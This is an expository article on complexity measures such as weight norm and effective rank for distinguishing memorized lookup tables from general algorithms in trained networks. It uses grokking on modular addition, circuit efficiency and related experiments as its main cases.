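# Complexity measures for telling memorized lookup tables from general algorithms in trained neural networks

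## Two ways to fit the same data: a lookup table or a rule

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Two trained networks can match the same examples perfectly but compute their answers in different ways, so checking those examples is not enough to tell them apart. One may be a lookup solution, which stores the answer to each example separately and fails on other inputs. The other may carry out a general algorithm, a computation that gives the right answer on every input of the task.

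A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network that should be lower for a general algorithm than for a lookup table. Of the many that researchers have proposed, four recur in work on this problem. The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The effective rank is the number of directions that a weight matrix uses in practice. The description length is the number of bits needed to write down the network, plus the bits needed to write down the data given the network. The local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, is the rate at which the set of nearly-as-good weight settings around a solution shrinks as the allowed error shrinks.

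### A table of 12,769 answers

The usual test case is addition modulo a prime number, for instance 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 40 + 50 gives 90 and 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind current language models, on this task. The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, with a one in a single place and zeros everywhere else, so the input doesn't show that 8 follows 7 or that the symbols stand for quantities.

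There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The training fraction is the share of them the network sees during training. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30%, or about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest, where a random guess is right 1 time in 113.

Each answer in the table is one of 113 values, which takes log2(113), or about 6.82 bits. The full table therefore takes about 87,100 bits, or 10.9 kilobytes, and a table of the 3,830 training answers takes about 26,100 bits. Because a + b equals b + a, the full table can omit nearly half its entries, and the remaining 6,441 take about 43,900 bits. These figures count only the answers and assume that the reader already has the list of questions. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, counts p^(p²) possible p × p tables with entries from 0 to p − 1. The base-2 logarithm of that number is p² log2(p), which matches the bit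 count for the full table. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) shows more generally that a typical set of N random labels has a complexity of about N times the logarithm of the number of possible labels.

The rule fits on one line, and its length hardly depends on the modulus. Raising the modulus from 113 to 1,009 increases the full table to about 10.2 million bits but changes only a few digits of the rule. At modulus 113, each further training example adds about 6.82 bits to a table and nothing to a rule, which is the basic reason to expect a complexity measure to tell them apart.

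Ordinary networks have ample room for the table, though. The transformers in the first grokking experiments had about 400,000 weights outside their input and output layers. At the usual 32 bits each, those weights take up 12.8 million bits, over a hundred times the size of the whole table for modulus 113. The network's file is the same size whichever solution it holds, so a useful measure has to reflect how much of that room the solution uses.

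### Grokking

Training lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Many of these experiments add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes the combination as pushing the network toward both correct outputs and small weights. If each possible setting of the weights is a point on a landscape whose height is the loss, a basin is the region around a low-loss solution. Lookup tables and general algorithms both have low training loss, so the training loss cannot distinguish them.

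In small arithmetic tasks, a single training run often produces a lookup table first and a rule later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, named this phenomenon, in which generalization arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. In their best-known run, a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of all the equations. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the held-out equations barely moved before 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. The grokking onset is the first training step at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold, which varies between studies. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), for instance, uses 90%, and dates memorization to the step where training accuracy reaches 99%. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113, test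 accuracy rose after around 10,000 steps.

The delay depends heavily on the training fraction. For the task of composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that around a training fraction of 25 to 30%, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rise together and there is no grokking. Weight decay helped more than anything else they tried, cutting the data needed to less than half of what most other interventions required. Grokking can occur without it, as in Power and colleagues' million-step division run and Gromov's experiments using plain gradient descent with no regularization. But Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers did not grok without weight decay or some substitute for it.

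Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand small networks on a task with sequences of ones and zeros and found that the outcome depended on weight decay. With too little, the networks kept a lookup solution. More weight decay produced grokking, still more led straight to the general solution, and too much prevented the networks from learning anything.

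This is useful for testing a complexity measure because the solution changes while the architecture, the data and the run stay fixed, and the experimenter can compute the measure at every step. Measured complexity tends to fall around the jump in accuracy, and *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tests whether the fall causes the jump or follows it.

In experiments by Power and colleagues, networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 did not generalize within the training budget, even with 95% of the equations in the training set. The formula is short, but the networks fitted its values as if they were random. The existence of a short rule for a task is therefore not evidence that a particular network has learned it, so a complexity measure has to describe the trained network rather than the task.

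### The rule that trained networks use

Nanda and colleagues analyzed a transformer that generalized on modular addition and identified its circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The circuit turns numbers into angles rather than adding them and then subtracting 113.

Place the numbers 0 to 112 evenly around a circle, so that the number a sits at the angle 2πa/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrap-around at 113 comes for free, because a full turn ends where it began. The network does this at several speeds, or frequencies. At frequency k the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so the numbers run k times around the circle. The network of Nanda and colleagues relied on five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and its computation has three stages:

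1. The input layer converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles at each frequency.
2. The middle layers multiply these together, using the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its partner for the sine. The result is the cosine and sine of the angle of a + b.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) and adds up the results over the five frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for any other c, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

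One frequency k is enough in principle, but some wrong answer always lies one 113th of a turn from the right one and scores 0.9985 against 1. At another frequency, that wrong answer lies farther from the right one and scores less, so adding the scores across frequencies widens the margin.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's outputs. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, and deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Using measures built from the known circuit, they also found that the circuit began to form around step 1,400, thousands of steps before test accuracy jumped. The network therefore contained both a lookup table and a growing rule for a long stretch of training.

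Other architectures learn versions of the same method. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 23. They found that each unit learned a single frequency and that together the units covered all 11 available ones. A single unit's output is noisy, but summing over many units largely cancels the noise and leaves a tall peak at the right answer, with lower false peaks at 2a and 2b. Gromov constructed by hand cosine weights that solve modular addition, and showed that training ends close to them.

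Pearce and colleagues built a network that does addition modulo 67 with perfect accuracy, using fixed cosine and sine inputs and five hidden units with 20 trained weights in total. At 32 bits each, those weights take 640 bits, against about 27,200 bits for the full lookup table. This slightly understates the rule's length, since the fixed inputs also need a line of code. An ordinary network trained from scratch on the same task had 3,216 weights and learned the same algorithm, spread over several frequencies and many redundant units. Gromov likewise found that a wider network contains extra copies of the same features and no new ones. Because trained networks can store a short algorithm so redundantly, a complexity measure has to discount the repetition.

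### Random labels as a control

Testing a complexity measure requires a network that certainly holds a lookup solution, and training on random labels produces one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers with random labels in place of the true ones. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten categories, a network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance for ten categories. The same network trained on the true labels with the same settings reached 85.75% on the test images. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor.

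The result ruled out several standard explanations of why networks generalize, since anything that depends only on the architecture or the training procedure is the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For the 3,830 training pairs of the modular task, each coded as 226 zeros and ones, that comes to 7,886 weights.

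The random-label control for modular addition likewise keeps the pairs, shuffles the answers, and trains the network again. The table still takes 26,100 bits, but there is no longer a rule to find, so the network can fit the data only with a lookup solution. A complexity measure fails if it gives this network the same value as a network that has grokked.

A trained network can also combine a lookup table with a rule. Power and colleagues replaced the answers to some training equations with wrong ones. The networks always reached 100% training accuracy, including on the wrong answers, and up to 1,000 of them did little harm to generalization. These networks stored a table of exceptions alongside the rule. A measure that returns one number for the whole network will give such a mixture an intermediate value, which does not show which inputs the rule covers.

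### Four demands on a measure

In modular addition, one can check whether a network generalizes without a complexity measure, by running it on the other 8,939 pairs. In other tasks there may be no test data, or the test data may resemble the training data so closely that a lookup table passes the test. The second problem arises even in arithmetic. The network in He et al. adds its two inputs before doing anything else, so it always gives (b, a) the same answer as (a, b). Their grokking run trained on three quarters of all pairs, and with a random split of that size, about 70% of the held-out pairs have a mirror image that the network has already fitted. He et al. found that the memorizing network was right on these mirrored pairs and failed on the pairs whose mirror images it had not seen.

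A number computed from the training data and the weights alone would avoid the problem. Learning theorists have long looked for one in the form of a generalization bound, an upper limit on test error derived from something measurable on the training set. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) cites guarantees for safety-critical uses as one reason to want such a bound. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) lists seven requirements for a good predictive theory, including that it predict how error differs between architectures and between training methods. Telling a lookup table from a rule is a more modest goal, with four requirements.

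A complexity measure that can tell a rule from a lookup table must be lower for the rule. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) states that networks trained on real labels should therefore have much lower complexity than networks trained on random ones. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) reports that four norms of the weights behaved this way in an image classifier trained on CIFAR10. The gap widened as the training set grew, as it should if a table gets longer with every example. The same family of measures does much worse on a harder test, in which all the networks have learned from real labels and differ only in how well they generalize. *Fantastic Generalization Measures* found that many norm-based measures performed poorly and that some ranked networks in the wrong order. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cites an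 evaluation of more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained models. In that evaluation, two measures that combine the norm with sharpness (how steeply the loss rises when the weights move a little) had rank correlations of only 0.36 and 0.40 with generalization, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

**A complexity measure must stay the same when the weights change but the function does not.** Many networks use rectifier units, which pass on positive values and turn negative values into zero. If the weight going into such a unit is multiplied by 10 and the weight coming out is divided by 10, the network computes the same function. But if both weights were 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01. Sharpness has the same weakness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a rectifier network can be rewritten as an equivalent one with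 arbitrarily greater sharpness.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested versions of sharpness that avoid this problem because rescaling does not change them. In these tests, mostly on transformers, sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate better than it tracked generalization. On the small permutation task, however, Power and colleagues had found a clear relation between sharpness and test accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.80. A measure can apparently do well on one small task and poorly on larger networks.

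**The measure must be computable.** The natural ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, but no general procedure can compute it, so practical work uses substitutes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) tries several and treats agreement between them as a sign that the result is robust.

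A complexity measure should be read together with the training loss, because a network that answers 0 to every question is about as simple as a network can be, yet it is wrong 112 times out of 113. Structure in the weights is not a reliable sign of a general algorithm. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network that began to generalize and then switched to memorizing while its input weights kept their periodic pattern.

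A harder case is a wrong rule that fits the training data. Suppose the training set contained only pairs with a sum below 113, of which there are 6,441, just over half of the total. Ordinary addition, without the wrap-around, fits every one and is simpler than addition modulo 113, so any measure that works as intended would give it a lower value. A random 30% sample rules out this mistake because about half of its pairs wrap around. But in a task where the right rule isn't known beforehand, nobody can check that the training set rules out such mistakes. A low value is then evidence of a compact solution, and whether that solution is right depends on which examples the network saw.

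## Weight norm: why a table should need larger weights, and when it does not

The weight norm is the easiest of the four measures to compute. Weight decay gives a reason to expect a general algorithm to have a lower norm than a table. If a rule can fit the training examples with smaller weights than a table can, a network trained with weight decay should end up with the rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a testable theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*.

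### Circuit efficiency

The softmax function turns a network's scores for the candidate answers into probabilities, and the training loss is the average over the training examples of minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. If a network gives the right answer a score of 5 and the other 112 answers a score of 0, the right answer has a probability of 57% and the loss is 0.56. Doubling every score doesn't change the network's answer, but it raises that probability to 99.5% and cuts the loss to 0.005. Varma and colleagues prove that once a network is right on every training example, multiplying all its scores by any factor above 1 lowers the loss.

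Larger scores usually require larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, acting like a penalty proportional to the squared weight norm. Training settles where the push toward larger scores balances weight decay.

Suppose the network contains two circuits, a table and a rule, that both get every training example right, and the network's final scores are the sum of theirs. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces scores of a given size with a smaller weight norm. The training loss depends only on the sum, so weakening the less efficient circuit and strengthening the more efficient one by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged and reduces the penalty. Gradient descent keeps making this exchange long after the network has fitted every training example, and if the rule is the more efficient circuit, test accuracy eventually rises.

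Replacing the table with the rule looks like grokking only if the network also learns the table faster than the rule. Varma and colleagues tested this in a deliberately crude simulation where two fixed sets of answers stood in for the circuits and training adjusted only how strongly each counted. With a norm of 1 for the rule, a norm of 2 for the table and a slow start for the rule, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. Raising the rule's norm to 4 kept the test loss high throughout. Starting both at the same speed removed the delay.

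The simulation assumed that the rule has a lower norm than the table. The argument for this assumption extends the earlier count of bits to weights. A table has to store each new training example, so the norm it needs to produce the same scores grows with the training set. The norm a rule needs stays constant because the rule already covers new examples. With only a few examples, the table should need the smaller norm, so there is a critical dataset size at which both need the same norm. Weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so its strength should not affect this critical size.

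### A worked case

To make predictions about a network from efficiency, we need to know how the norm grows with the scores. In a rectifier network with κ layers and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Varma and colleagues therefore assume that a circuit with norm P at output strength 1 has norm w^(1/κ)·P at output strength w. The penalty for several circuits is then proportional to the sum of w^(2/κ)·P² over the circuits.

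They prove that if κ is 2 or more, the arrangement with the lowest weight penalty gives all the output to the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, they prove that every circuit keeps a share proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is the circuit's norm. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so a circuit with half the norm gets eight times the output.

The following numbers are invented to show the crossing. Let the rule have a norm of 30 at output strength 1, whatever the size of the training set. Let each stored example add 0.9 to the table's squared norm, so that a table of n examples has a norm of √(0.9n). With κ = 1.2, the shares are:

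| Training examples | Norm of the table | Norm of the rule | Output shares, rule to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15 | 30 | 1 to 8 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 1 to 1 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 30 | 8 to 1 |

Suppose the critical dataset size is 1,000, the network trains on 4,000 examples, and the total output strength is 9. Measured in units of the rule's squared norm at strength 1, the penalty is 155.8 for a pure table and 38.9 for a pure rule. The lowest penalty is 36, reached when the rule supplies 8 of the 9 units of strength and the table supplies 1. The optimal network therefore still contains a small part of the table, even if it answers every test question correctly.

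On a test input, the rule supports the right answer, and in the simulation the table supports a wrong one. The network gives the answer supported by whichever has the larger share. The shares change gradually as the training set grows, but test accuracy changes abruptly near 1,000 examples.

### Testing for a critical dataset size

To measure efficiency directly, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 so that each contained, as nearly as possible, a single circuit. Training on random labels produced networks with only a table. Training on large datasets produced networks with almost nothing but the rule, which they confirmed by checking that the cosine pattern of the known circuit made up over 95% of the size of the scores. They then compared the norms of networks that gave the right answer the same score. The norm rose with the number of examples for the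 tables but stayed flat for the rules. However, norms varied widely between seeds (the random starting points of the runs), and the most efficient tables had smaller norms than the rules.

The theory also implies that a network should lose a rule it has already learned if the training set shrinks enough. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on a small subset. The rule still fits every remaining example, so only the penalty pushes the network toward a table. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. That size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. Ungrokking also appeared in nine other tasks, and in most of them the threshold did not depend on weight decay. This is good evidence for the theory, since few people would have expected a network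 to unlearn a correct rule that still fits all its data.

Near the critical training-set size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks on training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with clearly partial generalization, which they call semi-grokking. In their main example, test accuracy settled at 83%. Another network, trained on 1,532 examples, stayed near 55% for about ten million steps before its norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. The theory allows partial generalization but doesn't require it, because when κ is 2 or more, one circuit takes over completely.

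The critical size is less definite than the worked case suggests. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already grokked fell to that accuracy only when the data was cut to between 800 and 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which version of each circuit the network finds.

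In one of their runs, the norm fell for about 3,000 steps while the network still failed on unseen inputs, so a falling norm did not by itself indicate generalization in this run. The norm peaked by step 200, when the network had memorized its training set. The scores from both circuits kept growing until step 1,500 even as the norm fell, which Varma and colleagues tentatively attribute to training removing weights that neither circuit used. The test loss began to fall only at step 3,500.

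### A favourable range of norms

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed in *Omnigrok* that weight norm determines when a network generalizes. In their account, generalizing solutions lie in a range of moderate norms, which they call the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with very large weights quickly fits its training set while still outside the zone, and generalizes only later, when weight decay has shrunk its weights into the zone.

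If only weight decay acts on the norm, the delay can be calculated directly. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and λ is the strength of weight decay. Shrinking the norm from W₀ to W₁ therefore takes about ln(W₀/W₁)/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001, a network that starts at four times the favourable norm needs about 1,400 steps if λ = 1 and about 14,000 if λ = 0.1. Real runs take longer because the training loss counteracts the shrinking, but the formula matches the observed pattern that weaker decay means a longer delay.

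It also suggests a way to induce grokking, which Liu and colleagues did by doubling the starting norm of a "student" network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. Varma and colleagues regard this as compatible with their theory, since a large starting norm would slow down learning of the efficient circuit. The two accounts differ on what the norm measures. In circuit efficiency, it is the size of the weights a particular solution needs to produce outputs of a given size, whereas in *Omnigrok* it is a location in weight space that a network has to reach.

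### Setting the norm and measuring the delay

When networks generalize at a certain weight norm, the norm may help cause the generalization, or something else may both lower the norm and produce the rule. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports an experiment that separates these possibilities by setting the norm directly.

Its networks, which had two layers and no normalization, first trained freely on addition modulo 59 with 40% of the pairs. They passed 90% test accuracy at a weight norm of about 54.6. This norm changed little with the training fraction, moving only from 54.8 to 56.4 between fractions of 30% and 65%. But raising the weight decay from 0.3 to 3 lowered it from 63 to 49, and raising the modulus from 29 to 97 increased it from 42 to 67.

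The experimenters then repeated the runs with the same starting weights and data. After memorization, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor at every step so that the norm stayed at a chosen value. They used 16 seeds for each setting. The median number of steps to grokking onset was:

| Norm held at | Share of free-training value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
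| 46.4 | 85% | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 100% | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 115% | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 130% | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Over the first three rows, the delay roughly doubled each time the norm increased by a tenth of its free-training value. Varying the norm across the whole range changed the delay about 19-fold at the lower learning rate, while an eightfold change in learning rate changed it by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the row. Holding the network at its natural norm caused no delay, so the repeated rescaling did not cause the delay. A single rescaling followed by free training had almost no effect, because the norm drifted back.

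The runs at 130% of the natural norm show how earlier researchers could have mistaken slow generalization for a failure to generalize. At the lower learning rate, none of these runs generalized before step 20,000, so in an experiment of that length they would have looked like permanent memorizers. When the experimenters repeated the 130% setting for up to 160,000 steps, every run generalized. There was a lower limit on the norm, though. At modulus 31, networks held at 85% of their natural norm memorized the training set but did not generalize in the time allowed.

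This is strong evidence that the norm controls timing in these networks, but it counts against using the norm to identify the solution. In each held run, the network went from a table to a rule while the norm stayed the same. Circuit efficiency is compatible with this, because at a fixed norm the more efficient circuit gives larger scores and so a lower training loss. But the difference then shows up in the score per unit of norm, not in the norm alone.

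Holding the norm below its natural value speeds up grokking no more than stronger weight decay does, so only the delays at high norms are separate from the effect of weight decay. Grokking time rose more steeply with the norm in a one-layer attention model without normalization, where the median was 718 steps at 85% of the natural norm, 6,608 at 100% and 73,966 at 115%. On sparse parity, where the answer is whether an odd or even number of certain hidden input bits are set, even the delays at high norms matched those from weaker weight decay.

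### Similar norms at onset in six configurations

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared six set-ups on addition modulo 97, training on 20% of the pairs. They varied the architecture, weight decay and activation function. As the weight norm, they report the root mean square of the weights, which is the typical size of a single weight, at the step where test accuracy reached 99%.

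In the five networks of width 512, the norm at the onset of generalization was between 0.0160 and 0.0254, with a mean of 0.0219. One of these networks, with rectifier units, generalized 180,000 steps after fitting its training data, and another, with a smoother activation function called GELU, did so after 26,000, but their norms at onset were 0.0219 and 0.0225. Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function affects how fast the norm falls but not the threshold. The sixth network, of width 256, generalized at a norm of 0.0695. They attribute this to its having fewer weights, though it also had fewer layers than the other feedforward networks.

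The agreement depends partly on the choice of average. The root mean square divides by the number of weights, and the transformers have nearly three times as many as the wide feedforward networks. Based on a rough count of weights from the published layer sizes, the total norms are about 24 to 25 for the three wide feedforward networks, 30 for the narrow one, and 29 and 46 for the two transformers. By total norm, the outlier is one of the transformers rather than the narrow network. The two transformers differ only in weight decay, and the one with weaker decay generalized at the higher norm, as expected from the free runs in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*.

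Each configuration also had only one seed. The evidence supports the claim that networks of the same shape, under similar weight decay, tend to generalize at similar norms, but not that there is a universal threshold.

### The same function at a different norm

Multiplying the weights and biases of a rectifier layer by 10 and the next layer's weights by 1/10 changes the network's norm but not its output on any input. For example, if the two layers each have a norm of 20, their combined norm is √(400 + 400), or 28.3. After the rescaling it is √(40,000 + 4), or about 200.

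How much this matters depends on how the network was trained. If rescaling by c changes the two layers' norms from A and B to cA and B/c, the sum of squares is smallest when c² = B/A, where it equals 2AB. Weight decay pushes the network toward that balance, so after long training with weight decay, little of the difference between two networks' norms should come from arbitrary scaling. In a network trained without weight decay, or stopped early, the balance between layers partly reflects the starting weights. One could correct for this by replacing the sum of squares with 2AB for each unit, where A and B are the norms of its incoming and outgoing weights.

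Another kind of rescaling multiplies all the scores by the same factor. Multiplying every weight of a three-layer rectifier network without biases by 1.1 increases the norm by 10% and multiplies all the scores by about 1.33, but the network still chooses the same answers. Varma and colleagues therefore compared networks at equal scores.

Total weight norm is less informative in networks with layer normalization, a standard component of transformers. Layer normalization brings the activity inside the network to a standard scale, so the size of many of the weights before it hardly affects the output, and the total norm largely measures that size. In the transformer with layer normalization in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, the total norm at onset varied by 15 to 17% across training fractions. The norm of the final output layer, which comes after the last normalization and does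 affect the scores, varied by 3 to 5%. Holding the norm of one group of weights fixed delayed grokking by at most a factor of two.

### Grokking while the norm rises

A network can grok while its weight norm is rising, so the norm does not have to fall for a network to replace its table with a rule. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the pairs, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network generalized late, and its weight norm increased during training. The same happened when a network learned a quadratic function of many inputs. They note that the arithmetic result agrees with Gromov's earlier experiments without regularization.

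Kumar and colleagues explain the delay as a switch from lazy training to feature learning. In lazy training, a network's weights move so little that it behaves like a linear model built on the random features it started with, and it can still fit its data. It generalizes later, when it adapts its features to the task. Large starting weights can make a network lazy, and so can multiplying its output by a large constant.

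This let them test whether the norm itself caused the *Omnigrok* results. On handwritten digits, changing only the output multiplier removed the grokking induced by large starting weights. On a one-layer transformer, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed grokking, and raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. So the starting norm is one of several settings that affect the delay. Their account does not cover every case, since the transformer trained with weight decay departed from linear behaviour early and still grokked late. They conclude that the switch from lazy training is sufficient to cause grokking but not necessary.

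The weight norm rose in Kumar and colleagues' arithmetic run as the network generalized, so generalization doesn't require a falling norm. The run's loss was the squared distance from fixed targets, which larger scores would have increased. The rise therefore can't be explained the way it could be with the softmax loss and no weight decay, where one would expect the norm to rise whatever the network has learned, because larger scores always reduce the loss. But the rise doesn't establish, against circuit efficiency, that the rule on its own needs a larger norm than the table on its own. Without weight decay, nothing removes weights that the network no longer uses, so the total norm includes whatever remains of the starting weights and the table.

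Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report rising weight norms in a network trained with distillation. They first trained a transformer until it grokked addition modulo 113, then trained a second one on modulus 107 to match both the right answers and the first network's output probabilities. With only 20% of the pairs, the second network failed to generalize in 30,000 steps without distillation. With distillation, it generalized quickly, even without weight decay, and its norm kept increasing.

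The help from the first network makes this weaker evidence about ordinary training. Without distillation, the same kind of network trained on 30% of the pairs did not grok within 15,000 steps unless it had weight decay. Singh and colleagues' "critical threshold" of about 25% of the data is also a different quantity from the critical size in circuit efficiency. At modulus 107, 20% of the pairs is about 2,290 examples. Varma and colleagues saw networks generalize at modulus 113 with only 1,500 to 2,050 examples, in some cases after millions of steps, so a network that fails within 30,000 steps may not have had enough time.

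*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* cites a 2024 study by Golechha that used handwritten digits and film reviews instead of arithmetic. The networks grokked outside the expected range of norms, even without weight decay and while the norm was increasing. Golechha concluded that the norm is correlated with grokking but does not cause it.

### Penalties on something other than the norm

Other penalties can also replace weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a small network on addition modulo 97 with 40% of the pairs. Instead of the squared weights, they penalized either the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours networks with many zero weights, or a quantity that favours low-rank matrices. Both penalties produced grokking. Under the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary weight norm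 rose while the network generalized and continued to generalize.

They also prove a result about the delay that doesn't depend on which penalty one uses. Under certain conditions on the loss near the starting weights, training first fits the data while staying close to those weights. It then moves toward the solution the penalty favours, over a number of steps proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). If that solution generalizes, the result is grokking. Weight decay is one such penalty, and the *Omnigrok* formula above depends on the learning rate and penalty strength in the same way.

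The solution with the smallest weight norm can be wrong. Suppose the true values are (1, 0), and the only measurement available is that the first value plus half the second equals 1. The solution with the smallest norm is (0.8, 0.4), which has a norm of 0.89, while the true solution has a norm of 1. Penalizing the sum of absolute values instead picks the true solution, whose sum is 1 rather than 1.2. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues study the same problem with many unknowns, of which only a few are nonzero. They find that weight decay alone never recovers the true values in a shallow model, whatever the size of the starting weights.

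A general rule needs a lower weight norm than a lookup table only if small weights are enough to express the rule. Varma and colleagues' measurements indicate that small weights are enough for modular addition, once there are enough training examples.

### Control on timing and sign of the solution

Experiments directly support the weight norm as a control on when grokking happens, but only under certain conditions. Holding the norm fixed moved the onset by a factor of 19 in networks where the norm sets the scale of the output. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, which does not contradict this result. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete for that case, and suggest that gradient descent also has a weaker preference for efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay gets weaker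 but does not stop when it reaches zero. This remains a conjecture, and the lazy-training account explains some of the same runs without assuming this preference.

The norm is a much less reliable sign of what the network has learned. No fixed threshold guarantees that a network below it has learned a rule, since the norm at onset varies with weight decay, modulus and architecture. The norm therefore needs a reference, and the natural one is a random-label control trained with the same weight decay and compared at equal scores. Even then, the most efficient tables in Varma and colleagues' experiments overlapped in norm with the rules, so comparing a single pair of networks may be misleading. Below the critical dataset size, the comparison reverses, and a low norm is evidence for memorization. In the worked case with 250 examples, the table has half the norm of the rule.

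Such a comparison also assumes that both solutions fit the training data perfectly. Varma and colleagues point out that a language model combines many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, none of which gets every training example right. Efficiency is then not well defined, because there is no shared level of performance at which to compare the norms.

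## Effective rank: how it is computed and why a rule lowers it

Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a weight matrix uses, which the weight norm does not measure. It does not depend on the matrix's overall scale. The Fourier method for modular addition needs only a few directions, which is the main reason to expect a lower effective rank in a network that has learned a rule than in one that has memorized a table.

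### Singular values

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. If it receives every possible input vector of length 1, the outputs form an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched by different amounts along different axes. The singular values are the half-lengths of those axes. Any matrix is a sum of terms

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, as are the output directions, so the terms act independently.

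The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. This is nearly useless for a trained network, because the weights start random and training rarely makes a singular value exactly zero. A better measure would count large singular values fully and small ones only slightly.

The squared weight norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, so the norm and the effective rank summarize the same values in different ways. A matrix with one singular value of 10.95 has the same norm as a matrix with 21 singular values of 2.39, but it uses one direction instead of 21.

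### Definitions that disagree

Roy and Vetterli proposed the usual definition of effective rank in 2007. Dividing each singular value of a matrix by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is larger the more evenly they are spread, and the effective rank is e^H. If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, H is ln n and the effective rank is n, so a matrix with only one nonzero singular value has effective rank 1.

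Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and twenty of 1. They sum to 30, so the large value's share is 1/3 and each small one's is 1/30. The entropy of these shares is (1/3) ln 3 + (20/30) ln 30 = 2.63, and the effective rank is e^2.63, or about 13.9. Many researchers square the singular values first, which changes the shares to 100/120 and 1/120 and lowers the effective rank to 2.6. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, here 120/100 = 1.2. The participation ratio is the square of that sum divided by the sum of the singular values' fourth powers, here 14,400/10,020, or about 1.4.

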